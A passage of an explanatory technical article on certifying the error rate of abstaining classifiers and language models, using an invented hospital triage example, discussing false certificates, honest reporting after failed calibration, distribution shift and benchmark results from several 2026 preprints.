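The hospital may also require a minimum answer rate, β, so that the classifier saves the nurses enough work. *Certify or Refuse*, a preprint by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), studies when a system can meet both requirements. It defines the feasibility frontier as the highest answer rate at which the selective risk can stay within the target.

Suppose the hospital's patients fall into three groups, and within each group, nothing in the intake record distinguishes correct labels from incorrect ones.

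| Patients | Share of all patients | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 2% |
| Less clear | 20% | 10% |
| Hard | 20% | 44% |

The base risk is again 12%. With a 5% target, the classifier may make five errors per 100 answers. Of 1,000 patients, 600 are clear, and the classifier may make 30 errors on them but makes 12, which leaves 18 spare. On the 200 less clear patients it may make 10 errors but makes 20, so the spare errors fall to 8. Each hard patient it answers adds 0.05 to the errors allowed and 0.44 to the errors expected, which uses up 0.39 of a spare error. The classifier can therefore answer about 20 hard patients before its error rate reaches 5%, so the frontier is at 82% of patients answered.

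Liu and colleagues write this running balance as

$$\varphi(c) = \alpha c - \int_0^c \eta^*(u)\,du$$

where c is the answer rate and η*(u) is the error probability of the patient at position u when the hospital sorts all patients from safest to riskiest. The frontier is the largest c at which φ(c) is not negative.

The abstention floor alone would have allowed an answer rate of 92.6%. The frontier is lower because the classifier labels most of the hard patients correctly, so abstaining on them also removes many correct answers. A real system may not reach 82%. If its scores only distinguish the three groups, the highest workable answer rate is 80%, because the next lower threshold admits every hard patient. If its scores rank patients badly, the limit is even lower.

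This model therefore cannot meet a requirement of 90%, however many patients the hospital labels. It can meet a requirement below the frontier, but the evidence needed depends on the distance s between the requirement and the frontier. Liu and colleagues show that, close to the frontier and ignoring constant factors, the number of labelled cases needed grows as β/(κs)² and the number of unlabelled cases as β/s². The labelled cases establish the risk, and the unlabelled cases, which come from the population where the system will run, establish the answer rate. κ measures how far the error rate of patients near the frontier exceeds the target, a gap of 39 percentage points in the example.

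Raising the required answer rate from 80% to 81% roughly halves the distance to the frontier, so the hospital needs about four times as many cases of both kinds. The best achievable selective risk is 4.0% at an answer rate of 80% and 4.5% at 81%, and showing that 4.5% is below 5% takes much more data than showing that 4.0% is. The formulas leave out constants, so the hospital can't use them to calculate the sample size it needs.

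*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026), also a preprint, covers the case where new data resemble the calibration data. Its procedure certifies the selective risk, the answer rate and a measure of usefulness together, and returns "INFEASIBLE" if no pair of thresholds passes. As with LEC, this result can also mean that the operator had too few cases. A joint certificate needs more data because its separate guarantees share one failure probability, δ. Yu and Liu give each component a quarter of δ. With the exact binomial bound, testing at 2.5% instead of 10% would raise the requirement for a 5% target from 45 error-free answers to 72.

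### A certificate for a different population

Calibration can also succeed but produce a certificate that doesn't apply once the mix of patients changes. Suppose the hospital certifies a threshold at which the classifier answers for the clear and less clear patients, with a selective risk of 4%. In winter the mix shifts to 30% clear, 50% less clear and 20% hard patients, a change that could not be seen in the calibration data. The classifier still answers for 80% of patients, and its error rate within each group is the same as before. But its selective risk is now 7%, because a larger share of its answers are for less clear patients.

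Zhou and Wang deliberately produced the same kind of failure by calibrating on some groups and testing on others, and they traced most of the failures on real data to a few hard groups. As a precaution, they tried calibrating a separate threshold for each group and using the strictest one. This removed most of the failures, but the system answered very few cases because each threshold needed enough evidence from its own group alone. The method also gives no guarantee for a group that was absent from calibration.

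If only the mix of patients changes, while the classifier's error rate for any given kind of record stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. The hospital can then give more weight to calibration patients of the kinds that have become more common. Liu and colleagues show that certification remains possible when the operator knows the correct weights. But if the operator knows only an upper limit on how much more common any kind of patient has become, then for at least one choice of target and minimum answer rate, no valid procedure can be relied on to certify every achievable case, no matter how much data it has.

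Their practical method therefore requires an extra assumption. The operator divides patients into categories before seeing the data and assumes that all patients within a category have become more or less common by the same factor. The operator can then estimate those factors from unlabelled winter records. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee can fail, and the operator cannot tell from the unlabelled records by how much. Detecting a change in what the symptoms mean, such as a new disease that looks like a cold on arrival, requires newly labelled patients.

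Monitoring after deployment has a similar limit. Kotte argues that if the operator learns the true outcome only for cases the system answered, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee the target risk under arbitrary change. The operator also needs outcomes for cases where the system abstained. A hospital could obtain these, since physicians examine those patients too.

### Telling "impossible" from "not shown"

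After a refusal, the hospital should first check that its calibration patients resemble those it expects to treat. If they don't, it can't learn much about the new population from either a pass or a failure, and it should collect new data from that population.

Next, the hospital can count how many calibration patients the classifier answers at each threshold, which requires no labels. If every threshold has too few answers to pass even with no errors, the refusal was certain before calibration began. The hospital has therefore learned nothing about the classifier from the refusal, and it needs more calibration patients, a tighter bound or fewer candidate thresholds.

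If there were enough answers, the hospital should look at the observed error rates. When the observed rate is below 5% but its upper bound is above 5%, as with the 28 errors among 700 answers, the data are not enough to show that the true rate meets the target. Collecting data from more patients is then reasonable, but each new test is another chance to certify a bad threshold by luck. A hospital that tests at 1,000 patients and again at 1,250, each time at δ = 10%, may have up to a 20% chance of a false certificate. It should divide δ between the planned tests in advance.

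To conclude that the target is impossible to meet, the hospital has to reverse the test, as it would for a single threshold, and show that the risk is above 5% at every threshold that meets its minimum answer rate. It doesn't need to correct for the number of thresholds. If one of them met the target, the hospital would have to wrongly reject that one to reach the wrong conclusion, and the chance of this is at most δ. Without a minimum answer rate, the hospital can rarely conclude that the target is impossible, because it can't rule out a very strict threshold at which the classifier answered for three patients and was right about all of them.

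Liu and colleagues give a reason for each refusal, but their most common label for a failed risk test, "risk-starved", does not distinguish too little data from an impossible target. They use it when some thresholds met the minimum answer rate but none of those passed the risk test, which can happen in either case. They report that a target is infeasible only after estimating the frontier separately. In their question-answering test, which required a 60% answer rate, that estimate was 5% for one language model and 21% for the other, so more data would probably not have helped.

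When every acceptable threshold fails, the confidence score may be at fault, and the abstention floor helps show whether a better score could be enough. With 120 errors among 1,000 patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that the base risk is at least 10.3%. If so, the classifier must abstain on at least 5.6% of patients to meet the 5% target. If the hospital requires answers for 95% of patients, no confidence score can make this classifier meet the target, and the hospital needs a better classifier or a different requirement. If it requires answers for 90%, a better score might be enough and is worth trying before the hospital replaces the model.

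## What a system may truthfully report after certification fails

After a refusal, the hospital has to tell its staff something about the labels they were expecting. It could report that the system is "not certified", give an upper bound on the error rate, announce a looser target that the data support, or attach a separate confidence level to each label. The last three reports are true only if the hospital calculates them correctly.

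The guarantee also covers less than it seems to, because a calibration that certifies no threshold cannot certify a bad one and so always counts as a success.

### How many certificates are false

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for certification at a 5% target with δ = 5%. Of these, 950 miss the target, and each has the maximum 5% chance of passing anyway. The other 50 meet the target and pass 60% of the time.

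| Models | Number | Chance of passing | Expected certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss the target | 950 | 5% | 47.5 |
| Meet the target | 50 | 60% | 30 |

About 61% of the certificates are false (47.5 out of 77.5), although every test kept to its 5% limit. In general, if a share g of the models meet the target and each of those passes with probability w, the false share can be as high as

$$\frac{(1-g)\,\delta}{(1-g)\,\delta + g\,w}$$

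If half of the models met the target, the false share would be at most 7.7%. A hospital with one model and one calibration sample doesn't know g, so it cannot calculate this share for its own certificate.

The example is a bad case because it gives every bad model the maximum chance of passing, which a bad model has only when its true risk is barely above the target. Suppose instead that each developer fixes one threshold in advance and tests it on 59 answered cases, the smallest number that can certify a 5% target at δ = 5%. A model with a true risk of 12% then passes about once in 1,900 attempts. If all 950 bad models had that risk, they would produce half a false certificate on average, and the false share would be under 2%. The hospital cannot tell from the guarantee which of these situations it is in.

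A hospital whose system passes therefore can't tell its staff that there is a 95% chance the labels meet the limit. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that the main theorem of their paper on stability-compensated calibration does not imply "confidence conditional on passing".

Publishing only the successes causes part of the problem. If all 1,000 developers published an upper bound on their model's risk, regardless of its value, then on average no more than 50 of those bounds would be too low. Among the bounds of 5% or less, however, 61% would still be false. A hospital that commits in advance to publishing its bound, pass or fail, can explain δ plainly by saying that the method produces a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time.

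### A system that abstains after every failure

Wang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which abstaining after a failed certification does not help the people who do receive answers. Their method, SC-LEC, certifies a starting threshold on one sample and then may loosen it slightly using a second. In this case, the target is 20%, δ is 5% and the model is wrong 40% of the time. The model's confidence score gives no information about which answers are wrong, and the only candidate threshold accepts every case.

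The certification sample has 20 cases. If the model gets all 20 right, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, and the threshold passes. With even one error, the threshold fails. A model that is wrong 40% of the time gets 20 in a row right with probability 0.6^20, or about once in 27,000 attempts, which is far below the 5% rate of false certificates that the procedure allows. In nearly every attempt, the system abstains on everything. In the rare attempt that passes both samples, it answers everything and gets 40% wrong. Failed attempts contribute no answers, so the error rate among all answers ever given is 40%.

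Wang and colleagues also derive how far the averaged error rate can exceed the target under their method. If E[S] is the average answer rate, counting failed attempts as zero, then the error rate among answers is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\delta}{E[S]}$$

This limit rises as the system refuses more often, so the same δ guarantees less about the answers it does give. With a 20% target and δ = 5%, the limit is 25% if the system answers 80% of cases on average and 60% if it answers 10%. In the counterexample the limit is above 100%, so it gives the operator no information.

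### When the claimed guarantee is wrong

The same paper contains a separate counterexample to LEC, the rule that abstains on every input when no threshold passes. Wang and colleagues claimed that LEC keeps the error rate among accepted answers at or below α, averaged over calibration samples and new cases. Three of LEC's authors, including the first, also wrote the paper that refutes this claim.

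The counterexample uses a 20% risk target and 25 calibration cases. When the cases are sorted from most to least confident, the model is right on the first 10%, wrong on the next 10%, right on the next 40% and wrong on the last 40%. Its true selective risk is zero at an answer rate of 10%, 50% at 20%, 16.7% at 60%, and 50% if it answers everything. A sample of only 25 cases can easily include too few that the model gets wrong. LEC then accepts too many cases, because it accepts as many as it can.

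Wang and colleagues calculated the error rate among accepted answers exactly, by going through all 3,276 ways in which 25 cases can fall into the four groups. It is 20.8%, which is only slightly above the target but contradicts a theorem that was supposed to hold for every population. They trace the mistake to a step in LEC's proof that treats the calibration cases and the new case alike, even though the rule chose its threshold using only the calibration cases. They don't claim that LEC fails on every population, but an operator who uses it should not tell users that its guarantee holds. The operator could instead calculate a binomial bound on separate data.

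### "Not certified", and the temptation of the observed rate

After every refusal, a system can truthfully report "not certified at 5%", as long as nobody restates this as "unsafe" or "impossible". The report is not very informative, though, because it would be the same for a system with a true error rate of 4.9% and one with a rate of 40%.

The hospital can report that 4% of the labels were wrong in its test, as long as it puts an upper bound on the error rate next to that figure. Without the bound, the figure sounds as if the system met the 5% limit. Zhou and Wang simulated operators choosing a threshold because the observed error rate there was within the target. With 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, the error rate on new cases exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Zhou and Wang call this a "false sense of safety". The result contradicts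 no theorem, since this way of choosing a threshold never had a guarantee, but users would read "risk-controlled" as a guarantee.

### Why the hospital may report a weaker level

Suppose the hospital listed 20 candidate thresholds before calibrating on 1,000 patients, with a 5% target and δ = 10%. To search all 20, it calculates the exact binomial bound for each threshold using a twentieth of δ, or 0.5%. These are invented results for three of the thresholds, and the other 17 have higher bounds than the one in the first row.

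| Threshold | Patients answered | Wrong labels | Bound if the hospital had fixed only this threshold | Bound that allows for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 12 | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 28 | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.85 | 800 | 44 | 6.7% | 7.9% |

No threshold passes at 5%. The hospital can nevertheless report that at 0.95 the upper bound is 5.9%, even though it chose that threshold after seeing the results. If U(λ) is the bound in the last column, the correction ensures that

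$$\Pr_D\{R(\lambda) \le U(\lambda) \text{ for every candidate } \lambda\} \ge 1-\delta$$

When all 20 bounds are correct at once, the one the hospital picks is correct too, however it made its choice. The smallest level the hospital can certify is then the smallest bound in the column, 5.9%. Wang and colleagues rely on the same property when they choose a starting threshold after looking at the certification results.

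The hospital can't report the 4.4% in the first row, because it is the best of 20 results from a search and is likely to be partly luck. If the hospital had committed to the 0.95 threshold beforehand, that figure would have been valid and would have certified the 5% target. The report should also include the answer rate, because the smallest bound often comes from a threshold that answers few patients. A hospital that needs labels for at least 60% of patients would have to use a threshold of 0.90 and report 6.3%.

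### Retrying with looser targets

With these bounds, the hospital can also try a target of 5%, then 5.5%, then 6%, and stop at the first one that passes. U(λ) doesn't depend on the target, so each retry compares the same number with a different limit. Reporting 6% after two failures is less precise than reporting 5.9% but just as valid.

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't have this property. It can use the full δ for each test because any false certificate requires the first bad threshold in the order to pass, but which threshold that is depends on the target. Suppose the true risks, in testing order, are 4%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%. The first bad threshold is the second for a 5% target, the third for a 6% target and the fourth for a 7% target. Each has a chance of up to 10% of passing by luck, so a hospital that tries the three targets in turn can only be sure that its total chance of a false certificate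 is no more than 30%. To keep the total at 10%, it could plan the three targets in advance and test each at 3.3%.

Guarantees that hold only on average have a similar weakness. The theorem behind conformal risk control applies to a target that the operator chose without looking at the calibration data. If the operator loosens the target until the lists of labels are short enough, the theorem does not cover the final target.

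### Keeping the target and weakening the confidence

The hospital might prefer to keep the 5% target and accept lower confidence. Suppose it had fixed the threshold at 0.90 in advance and found 28 errors in 700 answers. The p-value for the 5% target is about 13%, so the threshold fails at δ = 10% but would have passed at δ = 13%. Reporting "certified at 5%, with 87% confidence" therefore looks like a harmless rewording.

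A hospital can't validly certify that its classifier's risk is at most 5% by setting δ, the certificate's stated failure probability, equal to its p-value. If it always did this, it would always issue a certificate. If the classifier's true risk were just above 5%, every certificate would be false, but the stated failure probabilities would average only about 50%.

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, studies how much harm such choices can do. In one of his examples, officials test a vaccine and can then vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, these actions cost 20, 100 and 500 units of harm, and the officials want the expected harm from a useless vaccine to be at most 1 unit. Any single action would be safe if they chose it in advance and took it only when the p-value times the harm was at most 1, which means p-values of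 up to 5%, 1% and 0.2%. If they instead look at the p-value and take the most drastic action it permits, the expected harm is

$$(0.05-0.01)\cdot 20 + (0.01-0.002)\cdot 100 + 0.002\cdot 500 = 2.6$$

With more actions to choose from, the expected harm can grow without bound. In a second example, the data influence which single action the officials consider. Grünwald puts the expected harm there at 3 units, but his rule as stated would reject the middle action for p-values between 1% and 2%, which lowers the expected harm to 2 units, still twice the limit.

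His solution replaces the p-value with an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The imaginary stake behind the betting bound is an e-value for the hypothesis that the risk is above the target. The hospital could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 0.96/0.95 for each correct label and by 0.04/0.05 for each wrong one, which amounts to betting that the true risk is 4% rather than 5%. If the true risk is 5% or more, the stake does not grow on average, so it has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10. A threshold whose stake reaches 10 therefore passes at δ = 10%.

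Unlike the p-value, the e-value also allows the hospital to choose δ afterwards, by reporting one divided by the final stake. If δ̂ is the failure probability that the hospital reports, and false is 1 when it issues a false certificate and 0 otherwise, then

$$E\left[\frac{\text{false}}{\hat\delta}\right] \le 1$$

A false certificate counts as 100 if the hospital reported a 1% failure probability, and as 2 if it reported 50%. The average of this count over all possible calibration samples is at most 1, so the hospital can only rarely issue a false certificate with a low reported failure probability.

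After 672 correct labels and 28 wrong ones, the stake is about 2.2. The hospital could therefore report a failure probability of 45%, compared with the 13% that seemed possible with the p-value. Few people would find such a certificate useful, and the hospital would do better to keep δ at 10% and report the bound of 5.1%. The hospital also has to fix the e-value, including the bet on 4%, before the data arrive. But anyone who wants to choose the confidence afterwards needs an e-value. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits the statistician Koning with a proof that every p-value that allows this is one divided by an e-value. Grünwald adds that statisticians have developed e-values systematically only since 2019, and that many standard problems still lack one.

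### A level that follows from the length of the list

The same idea applies to prediction sets. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) note in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* that a doctor may only have time to consider three or four diagnoses. They therefore fix the length of the list and use the data to determine the chance that it misses the true diagnosis.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) turns this into a full procedure. Each possible diagnosis gets a score that is higher the worse it fits the patient. The procedure divides that score by the average score of the true diagnoses in the calibration data, including the new patient's score in the average. The result is an e-value for the hypothesis that the diagnosis is true, and a list at level α̃ contains every diagnosis whose e-value is below 1/α̃.

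Suppose four diagnoses have e-values of 0.2, 0.9, 6 and 15, and the doctor wants at most two. Excluding the third requires 1/α̃ to be no more than 6, so the level α̃ is 1/6 and the stated chance of a miss is 16.7%. A list of three only has to exclude the fourth diagnosis, which lowers the stated chance to 6.7%. The doctor always receives a short list, so the procedure doesn't need to refuse.

The number on the list is easy to misread, however. For a level that depends on the data, Gauthier and colleagues give the guarantee

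$$E\left[\frac{\Pr(\text{miss} \mid \tilde\alpha)}{\tilde\alpha}\right] \le 1$$

Even when this guarantee holds, lists with a stated level of 1% can miss the true diagnosis more than 1% of the time. Suppose half of the patients get lists at 1% and the other half at 50%. The guarantee still holds if the first half have a miss rate of 2%, twice the stated level, and the second half have no misses, because the ratios of miss rate to stated level are 2 and 0, which average 1.

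Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation to get a statement that is easier to use. If the levels don't vary much from patient to patient, the overall miss rate is roughly at most the average level. The approximation can fail badly when the levels are very different. In the same example, the system could make no misses in the first half and miss every time in the second. The ratios are then 0 and 2, so the guarantee still holds, but the overall miss rate is 50% while the average level is 25.5%. Gauthier and colleagues also prove a related guarantee that doesn't need the approximation.

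The operator can't observe the true average level, so they estimate it from the calibration data. They treat each calibration patient in turn as new, compute the level that patient would have received, and average the results. Under some conditions on the scores, the error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration patients. A hospital could therefore report this average and compare it with its target to help decide whether to trust the lists as a whole. It should not print a patient's own level next to their list as if it were the chance of a miss.

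### Levels that match what happens

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) describes a method that gives each output its own probability level, which users can take more nearly at face value. The method splits a language model's answer into claims, scores each one and removes the doubtful claims, those with scores below a cutoff. Under an ordinary fixed guarantee, the remaining text must have a set probability, such as 90%, of containing no false claims.

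Filtering out claims to meet a guarantee can leave very little of an answer. In one example, a user asks how often a shingles vaccine is required, and GPT-3.5-Turbo replies in four sentences. The filter has to delete nearly all of the reply at the 90% level, but keeps almost all of it at 63%. These levels are the probability that everything in the filtered answer is correct, so a single false claim counts as a failure.

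Cherian and colleagues decide how to set the levels on separate data, unlike a hospital that loosens its target after a failed test. They split their labelled questions into two parts. On the first, they fit a function that predicts, from the features of a question and its answer, how far the level must drop to keep at least 70% of the claims. They then freeze the function and calibrate the cutoffs on the second part, holding each question to its own level. For a new question, the method reports the level with the filtered answer.

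These levels are guaranteed to be calibrated in the same sense as a weather forecast. Among similar questions, answers given a probability between 70% and 80% are entirely correct between 70% and 80% of the time. The operator chooses in advance the probability ranges and groups of questions, such as medical topics, for which this should hold. Exact calibration requires a little randomness in the cutoff.

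On four sets of medical questions, the issued probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the results on test questions. Most filtered answers kept at least 70% of their claims. With the level fixed at 90%, the filter had kept an average of 24% of claims with a standard score and 39% with a score that Cherian and colleagues had optimised for the task. In this experiment, "correct" meant only that GPT-3.5-Turbo itself judged that a reference answer supported the claim, and a language model had written many of the reference answers.

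The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, so it has no δ, and a particular hospital's levels could be off, though less so with more data. It assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. If the claim scores are only weakly related to whether the claims are true, the method issues levels too low to be useful. In a second experiment, on short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, the scores were worse, and Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography to keep the levels reasonably high.

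In a triage system, calibrated levels would let a nurse distinguish a label with a 97% chance of being right from one with an 85% chance, which a single bound for all labels cannot do. But if the hospital has declared that it accepts at most 5% error, a label with a calibrated level of 85% is still uncertified, and the level only shows how far the label falls short of the target.

### A sample notice

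The invented hospital with 20 candidate thresholds could use the following notice if it decided to show the labels at the 0.95 threshold despite the refusal.

> This hospital accepts at most 5 wrong labels in every 100 urgency labels shown to staff. Our test did not establish whether the system meets this limit. We tested the system on 1,000 adults who came to this emergency department between January and March 2026. It labelled 400 of them, and physicians found 12 of those labels wrong. Allowing for chance, the lowest upper limit we can support is 5.9 wrong labels in every 100. Our method sets this upper limit too low in at most 1 of every 10 such tests. The figure is an average over all labelled patients, so it may not hold for a particular group, such as patients over 80, or if the mix of patients changes. We did not test the system on children. A triage nurse assesses every patient, and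 if the nurse's assessment differs from the label, the nurse's assessment takes precedence.

The notice describes how often the method goes wrong. It does not use the phrase "we are 90% sure" because staff could take that as a probability about this particular system. Experiments would be needed to find out whether staff understand the longer wording any better.

Auditors need more detail than nurses do. Zhou and Wang recommend that reports on risk-controlled systems state the type of bound, δ and how the data were split. The hospital's technical file would therefore record an exact binomial bound, δ = 10% divided over 20 thresholds listed in advance, and a random sample of patients not used in training. It should also record every earlier calibration attempt, including the failed ones, because a bound from a third attempt must be corrected for the first two.

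If the hospital withholds the labels instead, the notice can be much shorter. Staff need to know that the system is off, that the test did not establish the 5% limit, and that nurses will assess every patient as before. The bound can go in the technical file, even when it is high. With one threshold fixed in advance and only five answered patients, all labelled correctly, the upper bound at δ = 10% is 37%, and anyone who later proposes switching the labels on should be able to see that number.

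## How often certification fails on benchmark data

Five studies from 2026, apparently all unreviewed preprints, tested calibration procedures on benchmark or simulated data. They report how often no threshold passed and how often a threshold's error rate on test data exceeded its target.

### Refusals in 716 language-model settings

Kotte ran the broadest test, with six open-weight language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models extracted names from text (three datasets), answered factual questions (two) and multiple-choice exam questions (two), and extracted fields from documents into structured JSON data (one). Kotte combined each model and dataset with up to six confidence scores and target risks of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which gave 716 settings. Each setting used 60% of the cases for calibration and 40% for testing, with δ = 10%.

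Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 settings, the empirical Bernstein bound in 72 and the betting bound in 80. Even the betting bound certified no threshold in 89% of settings. Over five random splits of the data, it produced 409 certificates, and the risk exceeded the target for only one of them.

Most of the certificates came from easy settings. Under the betting bound, 72 of the 80 certificates were for settings among the 88 in which the loss varied least from case to case. On the JSON task, the models' base risk averaged 3%, so they could often meet the target without abstaining. Kotte notes that the JSON documents follow templates, which may have made the task unusually simple. On the other seven datasets, base risk averaged between 33% and 80%, and almost no settings passed at a 10% target. Much looser targets helped only partly. At 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the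 name-extraction settings and 13% of the question-answering ones.

### Weak models, loose bounds and the order of testing

Few of these refusals were due to a loose bound. The betting bound certified 29 of the 665 settings that had failed under Hoeffding's bound. The amount of calibration data mattered more, though the gains shrank as it grew. The betting bound certified 4.2% of settings with 10% of each dataset used for calibration, 10.5% with 40%, and 11.9% with 70%. Because the last increase in data added so little, most of the remaining settings would probably still have failed with a moderately larger sample.

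Certification failed partly because of the models themselves. At a 10% target, the abstention floor for question answering averaged 58%, so the models would have had to abstain on more than half of the questions, and specifically on ones they would have answered wrongly. Many of the confidence scores could not identify those questions. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a score places a randomly chosen good output above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Outside the JSON task, AUROC was between about 0.49 and 0.62 for the two scores based on word probabilities, and between 0.60 and 0.82 for agreement among ten sampled answers. Kotte counts each score as a separate setting, so the 89% includes many attempts with scores that an informed operator would not use.

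The order of testing may have caused refusals too. Kotte's search starts at the strictest threshold at which the model still answers at least 20 calibration cases, and stops at the first failure. Under the betting bound, meeting a 20% target takes at least 26 answers, even with no loss on any of them, and stricter targets take more. If the model answered only 22 cases at the first threshold, the setting failed at all four targets even if all 22 outputs were perfect. Kotte does not report how often this happened, so we can't tell exactly how many of the 636 refusals under the betting bound came from the search procedure rather than weak models.

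### Uncertified thresholds on the same data

Zhou and Wang tested certified and uncertified thresholds on the same data. They simulated a detector that either clears a case or abstains. An error is a bad case that it clears. The uncertified rule picks the threshold that clears the most cases while keeping the observed error rate within the target. Each row below averages 100 runs, with 200 calibration cases, 5,000 test cases and δ = 10%.

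| Base risk | Target | Uncertified rule: answer rate | Uncertified rule: runs that overran | Exact binomial bound: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 85% | 49% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 98% | 9% | 55% |
| 10% | 20% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 73% | 0% |
| 30% | 10% | 59% | 63% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 83% | 59% | 48% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 70% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 27% | 58% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% | 54% | 4% |

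With the exact bound, the system had no overruns in these runs, but it answered 1% of cases or fewer in five of the nine rows. With Hoeffding's bound, it answered no cases in eight of the nine. The uncertified rule did no harm in the one row where the target was well above the base risk, because the detector could clear nearly every case and still meet the target.

The small calibration sample caused some of the refusals in this simulation. At a base risk of 30%, Zhou and Wang's score distributions imply that a threshold clearing about 35% of cases has a true risk of 5%, and that stricter thresholds have a lower risk, so the detector could have met a 5% target. But a threshold that clears 35% of cases would clear only about 70 of the 200 calibration cases, and the search required 149 cleared cases without an error.

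Certification failed on real recordings of machine sounds because the detectors were weak, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.65. Zhou and Wang used 1,400 clips from seven types of machine, half of them with a fault, and split them at random 50 times, with about 700 for calibration. Certified rules cleared almost no clips at targets up to 20%, and under 1% at a target of 40%. On a second task, telling real photographs from AI-generated ones, the detector was better (AUROC 0.835), and the rule using the exact bound cleared 10% of images at a 20% target and 72% at a 40% target. The uncertified rule exceeded its target in 20% to 68% of the splits for sounds and in 34% to 52% for images, compared with at most 2% for the certified rules.

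Kotte also tested uncertified thresholds, which overran far less often. At a 10% target, they overran in 7.5% to 12.5% of 40 combinations of model and dataset. But they abstained on about 85% of cases, and their average error rate was 2%, well below the target. Zhou and Wang's rule answers as many cases as the observed error rate permits, so a slightly lucky sample tends to cause an overrun. A wider margin reduces overruns, but without a bound the operator doesn't know how wide it needs to be.

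### Four targets for the same decisions

In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) used certification to decide when a language model may answer a multiple-choice question immediately and when it must first reason at length. The questions included customer requests to be sorted, public reasoning benchmarks and generated puzzles. They chose thresholds on 5,582 questions, using fixed-sequence testing, exact binomial bounds and δ = 5%, and tested those thresholds once on another 8,359. The table gives the share of test questions that each model answered immediately, with the error rate of those answers in brackets.

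| Target | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 6.9% (0.5%) |
| 2% | none | none | 3.5% (0.0%) | 10.5% (1.0%) |
| 5% | 6.5% (1.1%) | none | 24.5% (3.9%) | 23.2% (4.2%) |
| 10% | 16.6% (8.3%) | 17.0% (6.8%) | 38.3% (9.9%) | 37.6% (10.5%) |

A model tends to get questions generated from the same template right or wrong together, so Ding and colleagues count each such group as one case. A 1% target then needs 299 groups without an error. The search starts at the first threshold where the model answers that many groups, and a single mistake there is usually enough to end it. A few confident mistakes at the start of the search can therefore matter more than overall accuracy. This helps explain why, in the table, the 9-billion-parameter model got no certificate at the 5% target while the 4-billion-parameter model did, although the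 larger model is more accurate when it answers everything immediately (54% against 51%).

Qwen3.8-27B overran the 10% target with an error rate of 10.5%, which Ding and colleagues report as a failure of the criterion they had fixed in advance. The 95% interval runs from 9.5% to 11.7%, so the true risk could be above or below the target. The one overrun among the table's ten certificates can't be treated as a 10% failure rate and compared with δ, because all ten thresholds come from a single calibration sample and the thresholds for one model share many of the same questions. Counting groups instead of questions is also only an approximation, since a few large groups can dominate the error rate.

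The certificate covers only the immediate answers. When Qwen3.5-27B reasoned at length about every question, it still got 17% wrong. A user who receives both immediate and reasoned answers therefore can't apply the 5% limit to all of them.

### Calibrating on one source and testing on another

In the tests described so far, the calibration and test cases came from the same source. Kotte also calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, with a target error rate of 10%. Some transfers went from extracting names in news reports to extracting them in social media posts or Wikipedia text, and others went from trivia questions to questions typed into Google. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing. Adjusting the threshold after each answer still left 14 transfers above the target at each of the seven adjustment speeds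 tested.

These transfers are weaker evidence about certificates than they seem. The models' base risk on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so any system that answered freely would miss a 10% target. Eleven of the 16 transfers used Qwen models, and Kotte's results show no certificate at 10% for those models even on the two calibration datasets, so many of the transferred thresholds probably never had a certificate. A monitor that received the correct answer for every case, including those it did not answer, had no overruns in the same 16 transfers because it abstained whenever it could not certify the risk.

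Zhou and Wang isolated the effect of a new source more carefully by splitting the same simulated data in two ways. The data had six groups of cases, with base risks from 5% to 45%. When all six groups were in both the calibration and test data, the risk at certified thresholds exceeded the target in at most 1% of 100 runs. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the risk exceeded the target in 9% to 30% of runs, depending on the bound and the target. For the exact bound at a 10% target, the rate was 27% (95% interval 19% to 37%), clearly above the 10% that δ allows.

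The effect was uneven on real data. When Zhou and Wang held out three of seven image generators and used the exact bound, risk exceeded a 10% target in 2% of runs and a 20% target in 6%, both below δ. In a longer series at the 20% target, risk never exceeded the target when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators, and always did when it contained all three. For machine sounds, risk under the exact bound exceeded a 40% target in 18% to 26% of runs with three of the four scoring methods. With one of these three methods, it exceeded the target in 63% of runs that tested on valves, the hardest machine type, and in no other runs.

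In the simulation at a 10% target, the precaution of using the strictest threshold from any calibration group cut overruns from 27% to 1% of runs, but it also cut the answer rate from 0.62 to 0.02. Each group had only 200 calibration cases and needed about 83 cleared cases without an error. At a 20% target, where 39 were enough, the answer rate fell less sharply, from 0.90 to 0.28. Even with the same precaution, the uncertified rule still overran in 20% to 23% of runs.

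### A method that almost always refuses

Liu and colleagues required both a maximum risk and a minimum answer rate in a population whose mix differed from the calibration data. They simulated 1,024 combinations of population and requirements, with at least 1,000 runs of each and δ = 5%. A version of their method that was given the exact change in mix issued certificates in 583 combinations. The practical version, which has to estimate the change, issued them in 8. Neither version issued a false certificate in any run. A rule that used estimates without any margin for error reported success in at least one run of every combination, and about 18% of its runs broke one of the two requirements.

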